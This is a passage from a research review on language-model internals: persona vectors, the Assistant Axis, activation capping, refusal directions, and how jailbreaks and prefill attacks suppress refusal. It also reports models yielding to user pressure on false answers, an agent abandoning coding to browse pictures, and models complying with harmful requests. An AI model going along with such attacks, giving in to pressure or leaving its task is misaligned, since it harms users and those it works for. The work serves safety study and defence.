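For jailbreaks, the theory predicts a window in the first few tokens, because refusals nearly always start in a recognizable way. This would explain why an attacker who can write the start of a response can often prevent a refusal. The theory also predicts that training on responses that begin harmfully and then become safe should help against jailbreaks, since a harmful opening would no longer rule out a safe ending. In other cases, the window may come later. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude stopped coding and began browsing pictures of Yellowstone. The window there would be when it first chose to look for the pictures.

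In their experiments on three models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, critical windows in math and reasoning problems often coincided with mistakes. The jailbreak example models how commitment could happen, but does not show that a particular jailbreak works this way. A short window also does not require a discrete internal state, because the kinds in the theory are kinds of text, and a continuously varying probability over them is enough to produce the jump.

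### Testing whether the new behavior persists

A stronger test for discrete states is to remove the cause. A system with two stable states can stay in the second after the push that put it there has stopped, as a light switch does. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. To test for it, a researcher raises the dose until the behavior switches, lowers the dose or removes it, and then compares the behavior with that of the same model in a clean context. If there is hysteresis, plotting behavior against dose gives one curve as the dose rises and a different one as it falls.

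*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows the gap that a stored state can produce. Its agents had an explicit variable for mood, which worsened and then recovered. The area between the two curves was zero without that variable, 4.36 when mood adjusted gradually, and 21.19 when mood also had strong inertia. These moods were continuous, so a gap alone does not prove that there are two states. Waiting can distinguish the two cases, because a variable that merely lags will catch up, whereas a system in a second stable state will stay there.

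Language models complicate the test because the text they generate remains in the context. A transformer carries only the text and the activations it stored while processing it from one token to the next. If the cause was only a prompt, deleting the whole conversation must therefore restore the original behavior. If the conversation stays, the behavior may persist merely because the model is continuing what it has already written. A good test must vary the original cause and the generated text separately.

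Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model misleading hints, such as that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted its opening sentences after the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single jump. Any reasoning that leads to that answer would be expected to cause some increase. Still, the experiment shows that a cause, such as a hint, can keep affecting a model's answers through earlier text after the cause itself is gone.

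Liu's single-neuron study found the same thing for a change of language. After he stopped stimulating a neuron that made the model write Chinese, the model continued in Chinese in 83% to 100% of cases. Liu concludes that this persistence came from the text already generated, not from a state maintained by the neuron. When he gave the unstimulated model an opening already in Chinese, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 with its normal opening.

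### Recovering from pressure or a lost persona

Shnaidman tested whether a model recovers after a user pushes a false answer and then withdraws it. In Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, the user's pressure rises from a weak suggestion to strong insistence, after which the user asks the model to ignore it and answer factually. The measure of hysteresis is the probability of the false answer after this reset, minus its probability in a clean context. The experiments covered seven models and two sets of 500 questions, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and the harder MMLU-Pro. Results for four of the 14 combinations show how much the models differed:

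| Model and questions | Clean context | After pressure | After reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 |

Under a strict standard for returning to normal, the reset worked for only two of the 14 combinations. Having the user admit the mistake did no better. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked for 11, and removing the pressure from the context worked for all 14. The last result mainly confirms that the test was set up properly, since little remained in the context to influence the answer.

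Removing the pressure one turn at a time gave a more informative result. In five combinations with large effects, the average gap was 0.46 with the full conversation, 0.41 without the strongest turn, and 0.28 without the two strongest. It reached zero only when all the pressure was gone. This looks more like evidence adding up, with the first suggestion contributing the most, than like a state that either persists in full or ends. However, the averages could hide abrupt changes on individual questions. In another condition, Shnaidman left all the pressure in place but added trusted evidence for the correct answer. The average probability of the false answer fell to 0.045, compared with 0.404 after an ordinary reset, so the models could still abandon the false answer.

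Controls rule out some simpler explanations. Neutral conversations of similar length produced no gap, and when Shnaidman shuffled the answer labels, the models followed the content of the false answer, not its old letter. But the conversation also contained the models' own earlier answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the effect of the models' tendency to stay consistent with those answers.

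Researchers should also measure the behavior in question instead of the overall similarity of the text. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an agent that still behaved differently after researchers restored its original self-description. Its accumulated memories could explain the difference, but so could the change of context, since almost any such change alters the wording of a response. Changing just two sentences of the self-description made the responses very different by edit distance.

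A personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, provides a cleaner test of whether a persona persists. One day the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to a software fault. The software included Paul's persona in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) when a session began, but left it out on later turns. The model still received the conversation itself.

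When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault after one or more automated status checks, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as another person. More status checks did not make failure more likely. The agent failed in none of the 20 sessions where the persona was present on every turn, and restoring the missing instructions fixed the behavior in all ten sessions where he tried it. This pattern fits a persona that depends on the current context, and agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's persona depends strongly on the latest message.

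Conversation alone could also preserve the persona. After a rich exchange with a person, none of 20 agents lost track of who they were when the instructions disappeared. When a user contradicted a confused agent, it sometimes resumed talking normally, but this did not prove that it had recovered the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 such agents whom he was talking to, only one identified itself primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. He revised the categories for this count after seeing ambiguous answers, but the original categories gave a similarly large difference.

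### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Long conversations may have attractors, which are patterns that they move toward from different starting points. Ko and Geiping describe an example that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied debates, mostly 20 turns long, on 20 controversial topics. They converted every response to a vector with a separate text-embedding model and subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of the same model started in a similar region, then gradually moved toward a region characteristic of that model. Repeating some debates with different random seeds led to similar regions, and so did removing the assigned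 roles of supporter and opponent.

One of their measures does not support their conclusion that the models' endpoints lie in separate regions. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treat a value above 1 as evidence of separation. The squared distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both, so this ratio can't be below 1, and two identical sets would score 2. The reported scores for eight models range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. The repeated debates and the diverging paths are better evidence of separate regions.

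When different models debated, they usually influenced each other only partly. Their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partners' usual endpoints, and Claude Haiku about a quarter, though both also moved in other directions. Continuous influence explains these intermediate positions more easily than a few discrete states do. A researcher could test whether an endpoint attracts conversations by pushing a conversation away from it, then stopping and seeing whether the conversation returns.

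### Basins within a single pass through the model

The best evidence for discrete regions comes from activations. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the barriers described in the previous section, also compared activations from real text with artificial ones that had similar statistics. Barriers were a feature of the real activations, and their height distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher in every model. As artificial activations passed through successive layers, they came to resemble real ones in how their length changed. The researchers interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual activations back toward regions the model can use.

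*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found a related pattern with small changes to the residual stream. The model largely absorbed them, but it was more sensitive to changes along directions that probably represent a meaningful feature than to changes along mixtures of two such directions. A system that removes noise while preserving meaningful differences should behave this way.

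These results support regions with fairly sharp boundaries. However, the correction happens across layers while the model processes one token and is not a memory that lasts from token to token, so a basin can make a switch abrupt without making it persist.

Models sometimes recover partway through a response, even while steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines responses in which a steered model stops, restarts and corrects itself. Removing internal features associated with this behavior reduced explicit restarts by 25%, so those features contribute to it. It is unclear whether gradual recovery is also common, because an automatic judge designed to count it too gave much higher scores than people did.

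The refusal experiment by Finlayson and colleagues comes closest to connecting basins with persistence. After they steered the first token, later tokens entered the refusal basin without further steering. The model may have been continuing the refusal it had begun to write, or drawing on the stored activations of the steered token. Keeping the text but recomputing those activations without steering would distinguish these explanations. If the refusal continued, the text alone would be enough to sustain it, as it was for Liu's switch to Chinese.

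## Extracting a direction for a persona

Behavior can reveal that a model has left its usual persona, but measuring the change in its activations requires a direction to measure along. To find one, researchers tell a model to adopt a persona, then compare its activations with those from other answers to the same questions.

### The procedure

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the most common method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Despite the name, a persona vector usually represents one trait, such as sycophancy, and not a whole character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Lu and colleagues both built on the method, which goes roughly as follows:

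1. Write pairs of contrasting instructions. For the trait "impolite", one tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay respectful.
2. Write questions that could bring out the trait without mentioning it, and have the model answer them under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another language model score the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
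4. For each remaining answer, average the residual stream over all the answer's tokens at a given layer.
5. Take the difference in means between the answers that show the trait and those that show the opposite.
6. Repeat this at several layers and choose one.
7. Test the direction on new questions, without the instructions.

The filter matters because safety-trained models often refuse to play a bad character. Suppose evil answers average 6 along the direction of interest and all other answers average 1. If the model refuses half the time when told to be evil, the unfiltered mean is 3.5, and the difference shrinks from 5 to 2.5. Without the filter, the vector also includes whatever distinguishes refusals from ordinary answers.

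Researchers average over the answer rather than the prompt because they want the model's state while it is acting in character. But each token of the answer can draw on the instruction through attention, so the vector may partly represent the instruction. The last step leaves the instruction out for this reason. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with each vector on 20 neutral prompts not used for extraction, and ran random and shuffled controls.

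The best layer depends on how the direction is used. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper that reviews this research, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. One explanation is that the model's response is already determined before the late layers.

Extracting the direction a second time is also worthwhile, because it shows how noisy the direction is. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compares two independent extractions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.969 in English but only 0.886 in Swahili, so a monitor for Swahili would start with a noisier direction.

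Writing the prompts doesn't require a powerful model. *PERSONA* (2026) used a model of about a billion parameters to write them, and the resulting vectors controlled the personality of Llama-3-8B better than a simple prompt did. The procedure fails entirely for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered the direction for one such trait by using a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

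### What persona vectors can monitor

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues first extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used the vectors to predict how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and could induce or suppress the change by steering along them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering unsafe training data as another use. These uses mostly concern personas that a model acquires in fine-tuning, whereas a conversation monitor has to detect when an already trained model changes character.

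### When persona directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for when in training these directions first appear. They extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose makers have published intermediate versions. A model at that stage can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers instead described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do on finding a neighbor's wallet.

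Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so the directions changed considerably but kept some of their effect. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for the evil persona taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version. A persona switch can therefore bring out something the model learned in pretraining, even if no one later trained it to adopt that persona.

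### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues extended the method from traits to whole characters, to see where the default Assistant lies among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 275 roles that included an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge separated answers in which the model fully played the role from those in which it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. The researchers averaged the two groups separately and kept only averages of at least ten answers, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

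They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Although there were several hundred vectors, a small number of components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles: four in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations from ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

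The first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When each component is scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of the consultants' end on the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine.

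This suggested a simpler way to get the direction:

Assistant Axis = mean(h | default Assistant) − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and above 0.60 at every layer. The two directions are not fully independent, because both depend on the role vectors, but the default answers were not used to find the component. A cosine of 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, because the first component did not clearly separate the Assistant from other roles in Llama 3.1 70B.

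Repeating the extraction takes fairly little compute. Yoo and colleagues used only 30 roles and 50 questions on Qwen, and their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

To test the axis, Lu and colleagues gave the models job titles and steered them away from the Assistant. Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With steering, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. The axis therefore runs from a fairly specific character, the Assistant, to a range of other personas.

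### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues next measured how models move along the axis when nobody assigns them a role. Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, or the nature of AI. All three models drifted away from the Assistant in the conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI. They stayed close to it in the coding and writing conversations, except that Gemma drifted somewhat when writing.

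The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into vectors with a separate embedding model and used regression to predict the model's position from them. The latest message explained much of the model's position in its next response (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

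A separate experiment tested whether this position matters for safety. A model answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the correlation squared).

Much of the remaining variation depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. A monitor can therefore use a high projection as a sign of relative safety, but a low one doesn't distinguish a harmless character from a dangerous one. Adding a vector for a trait such as evil to the monitor might help tell them apart.

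### Drift in long coding sessions

The finding that coding keeps models in role comes from short conversations. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At different points in each session, they copied the context so they could ask the model a personal question, such as its favorite programming language, without affecting the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of similar length. A judge scored how Assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3.

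After one of these sessions, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after the filler. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might choose Python. In later tests, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 points, while GPT-6's hardly changed.

The shift usually came early and did not keep growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it after one agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 showed it between the fifth and 25th steps. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be real working context in general, not the history of a particular project.

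The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, one judge's scores fell by an average of 0.17 points, while another's rose by 0.12. The changes were mainly in the models' tone and willingness to express preferences, and the models continued to identify themselves as AIs.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured activations while models were discussing code, because a model may stay in role for a coding question and still answer a personal question differently afterward. Ding and colleagues also tried to undo the shift in Qwen3-32B by steering at layer 32. This restored the model's position on the Assistant Axis but made its answers slightly less Assistant-like. The test covered only one layer and three nonzero steering strengths, but it suggests that a monitor could show a normal projection while the model's behavior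 remains abnormal.

### Gradual movement or a discrete switch

The conversations that Lu and colleagues studied look more like gradual movement than a switch between two states. But their curves average over the tokens in a response and over many conversations, so they could hide abrupt changes. Even truly gradual movement could produce a sudden change in behavior, as in the belief model of in-context examples.

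The strong effect of the latest message is evidence against a persona that stays fixed once adopted. A conversation in which a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information is further evidence. Qwen consistently complied with harmful requests at first, but after several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

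The R² of 0.10 for changes between turns is less informative than it looks. Suppose a model's position depended only on the latest message, plus random noise. The change in position would then also depend on the previous message, which the regression did not include. If successive messages were unrelated, the R² for the change would be only half the R² for the position, and it would be lower still if they were similar. An R² of 0.10 could therefore occur even if the model's previous position had no influence. But it doesn't rule out such an influence, because each message also reflects the conversation so far.

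Beckmann and Butlin argue for discrete personas. They propose that a model tends to settle into a few regions of activation space and is hard to move out of them. As evidence, they cite findings that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice pushed models in very similar directions, and that a model is hard to bring back once a conversation has made it act evil. These findings support the idea of preferred regions but don't show sharp boundaries between them.

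They also ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts from one turn to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being and, without changing the text, moved the stored activations for the model's earlier responses about 15% toward the Assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten answers before the edit and a language model in all ten answers after it.

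The persona therefore depended partly on how the model had encoded its earlier responses, not just on their wording. The encoding is not a separate memory, because the model would compute the original activations again if it reread the text. The experiment used only one conversation.

In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's answers as the Assistant, as an assigned character and as the author of a story. Assigned characters retained a core of features associated with the Assistant, but characters in stories did not. Playing an assigned character therefore seems to modify the Assistant more than replace it.

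Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish detached answers from immersed role-play or storytelling. These features sometimes became active in the default Assistant when a user expressed strong emotion, and the model's responses then became theatrical. This shift was immediate in Gemma 3 4B but gradual in Llama 3.1 8B, where it took several turns.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Ordinary steering pushes every activation toward the Assistant, including those that were already normal. Activation capping changes only activations whose projection falls below a threshold τ:

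new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis. If the projection h·v is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 1 below τ, so capping adds 1 × v and gives (2.6, 1.8). The new projection is 1.56 + 1.44 = 3, which equals τ. The activation (4, 5) has a projection of 6.4, so capping leaves it unchanged.

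The formula works only if v has length 1. Suppose v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activation h is (2, 1), so h·v is 10. If the threshold is 15, the formula adds 5v, which raises h·v to 135 instead of 15. An axis obtained by subtraction should therefore be divided by its length first.

Lu and colleagues capped several adjacent layers at once, layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in their role and trait data, which was close to the average projection for ordinary Assistant answers. For another model, that average is probably a better guide than the percentile, which depends on the mix of roles in the data.

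Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the study.) The 1,100 test prompts all used jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, so the result may not apply to other kinds of jailbreak. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 36% of answers harmful.

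The researchers also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so the reported trade-off is probably somewhat better than it would be on new ones. They did replay several longer conversations with the chosen settings. In one, the uncapped model had encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI, while the capped model responded more cautiously. The capping results cover only Qwen and Llama, both tested without extended reasoning.

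A threshold set in English also fails in other languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average activation during ordinary answers was below the English threshold. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal behavior in those languages, and a monitor with the same threshold would raise false alarms on ordinary conversations.

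## Testing whether a direction causes the switch: refusal and jailbreaks

A direction that tracks a behavior may not control it, as Ding and colleagues found when they steered a model back along the Assistant Axis. Researchers have tested causation most thoroughly for refusal, which is easy to score and which a jailbreak can switch off.

### The single refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A chat model's input ends with a few formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. At each of these tokens and at every layer, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each difference gave a candidate direction. They kept the one that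 best removed and induced refusal on separate validation prompts, with little other change in behavior.

Arditi and colleagues then tested the direction on new requests. Ablating it at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

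General damage to the models does not explain the effect of ablation. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics that models often avoid.

The evidence for necessity is weaker in some settings. In another test with the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4% when it had its default one. Apparently, something else could still keep the model from complying. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

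They also examined one jailbreak, a meaningless string generated by an optimization program and appended to harmful requests. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the string lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This suggested that a jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal direction, but the test covered only one string and one model.

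### Cones and categories of refusal

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that only one such direction exists. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim that only one exists. It uses gradient descent, rather than averaged activations, to find directions that meet two conditions. Adding the direction more strongly must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its answers to harmless ones.

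They extended the search to a cone, a region in which every direction should control refusal:

cone = all vectors λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where each λ is zero or positive and at least one is positive

Here the b's are perpendicular directions of length 1. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The cone excludes negative coefficients because subtracting a refusal direction should weaken refusal.

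Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. Ablation worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, so five is not a count of distinct refusal mechanisms.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its projection onto r unchanged at that layer. But later layers are nonlinear, and the researchers found that ablating one direction weakened the other in those layers. They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. A search that penalized such changes still found several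 directions that controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed refusal more effectively than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

A search that optimizes directions for their effect on refusal may find some that can control refusal but that the model doesn't normally use. To test whether text can influence one of the independent directions, the researchers optimized strings to suppress it, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that text can influence the direction, but not that the model uses it when refusing an ordinary harmful request. The search also trained every direction toward the same target responses, which may have made the directions less distinct.

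*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares directions found from 11 sets of prompts that gave the model different reasons to refuse, including harmful requests, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond its abilities. The directions clearly differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. But steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The effects differed mainly in how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more information.

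Ablation separated the categories better. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. A direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal more broadly.

These findings contradict the claim that only one refusal direction exists, but they are compatible with the original experiment if "single" means that one direction is enough. Several directions can each trigger refusal, possibly by feeding into the same later computation, which would explain why steering along them has such similar effects.

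### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The original contrast can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) added harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last formatting token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

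Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not tell them apart. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For a harmful request, the correct answer is now an agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues summarize the typical results as follows:

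| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as a change in the model's assessment of harm would. The refusal direction produces "No" in both cases. It is unlikely to make a harmful request seem harmless, so it probably just promotes words of refusal. If so, the "No" for a harmless request doesn't show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same, because the direction would have produced that word either way. When a reader raised a similar problem, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words without representing a decision to decline.

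They also report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, but a low cosine is weak evidence for separate concepts. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, withdrew an argument based on a similar value. The test set had contained many harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, and models often refused these. The supposed refusal direction had partly captured the alarming words. When Kwon varied the harm and wording of requests separately, a small Qwen model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless requests with such words and 8% of those without. Refusal thus depended mainly on harm, although the harmless requests came from two datasets and may have differed in other ways.

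Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2. It recognized 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, recognized 17.8%.

### Different attacks change different signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three classes of jailbreak and found that they affect these signals differently. They measured harmfulness and refusal at the end of the prompt, then extracted two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the response. The table gives their results for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B:

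| Attack class | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Both signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | High | High |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The model complied with reworded requests even though its refusal signal was high, which is hard to explain if a jailbreak must suppress refusal. In all the attacks, signs of harm reappeared while the model was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal then comes too late, because the response has already begun.

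These measurements show what can be read from the model's activations, but they do not establish what caused it to comply. They also depend on the layer. The table describes layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. At layer 12 the directions largely overlap, so a researcher who looked only there might not find three different patterns.

The researchers used these findings to design a training method, also called HARC, which makes the two signals rise together on harmful requests. Let p be the cosine similarity between an activation and the relevant direction, and let m be a minimum value. For a harmful prompt, one part of the training loss is

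max(0, m − p for harmfulness) + max(0, m − p for refusal)

If m were 0.5, a prompt with a harmfulness score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training would raise the refusal score. A similar term applies to the response, and other terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and preserve its normal behavior on harmless ones.

HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it only to 15.7% and 25.7%, so HARC's additional training terms helped. But attacks that hid requests in code succeeded 29% of the time in Llama, down from 35%. The training can strengthen a harmfulness signal that already exists, but these prompts produced almost none. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the protection by fine-tuning on about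 160 harmful examples.

### A worked example of controls: prefill attacks

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, usually a short phrase of agreement, and the model continues from there. These words come after the request, and a transformer's activations at one position can't depend on later positions. The activations at the request must therefore be the same with and without the attack, as must any measurement of harmfulness taken from them.

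Kwon measured how strong that reading was and whether behavior followed it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A linear probe's harm score averaged 0.975 on the harmful requests that the model then answered, compared with 0.055 on harmless ones. Three other models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The attack was weaker on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still refused 24% of the time.

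The harm reading still had some influence. With a weaker opening phrase, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and its harm scores predicted, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, which ones it would refuse. A probe on the prompt could detect harmful requests regardless of the attacker's opening phrase, though Kwon's probe transferred poorly to requests that were worded differently.

To find out why the model complied, Kwon made several changes to Qwen2.5-1.5B during the attack and paired each with a control:

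| Change during the attack | Refusal | Control | Refusal with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation with an average from harmful requests | 100% | Use an average from harmless requests | 100% |
| Add the harm direction | 48% | Add a random direction of equal length | 14% on average |
| Add the difference between refusing and complying states | 74% | Add a random direction of equal length | 0% |
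| Block attention to the attacker's opening words | 24% | Block an equal amount of attention elsewhere | 1% |

In the control for the first result, activations from harmless requests restored refusal just as well. The result therefore isn't specific evidence that harm information restores refusal, though without the control it would look like the strongest evidence for that claim. Replacing the whole activation seems to disrupt the continuation that the attacker started, after which the model returns to refusing.

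Adding only the harm direction restored more refusals than its control did, by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). The effect also held when Kwon extracted the direction from 200 requests and tested it on 100 others, with refusal at 42%, compared with 13% for random directions. However, results for the original 24 random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so the harm direction restored more refusals than the average random direction but fewer than at least one of them.

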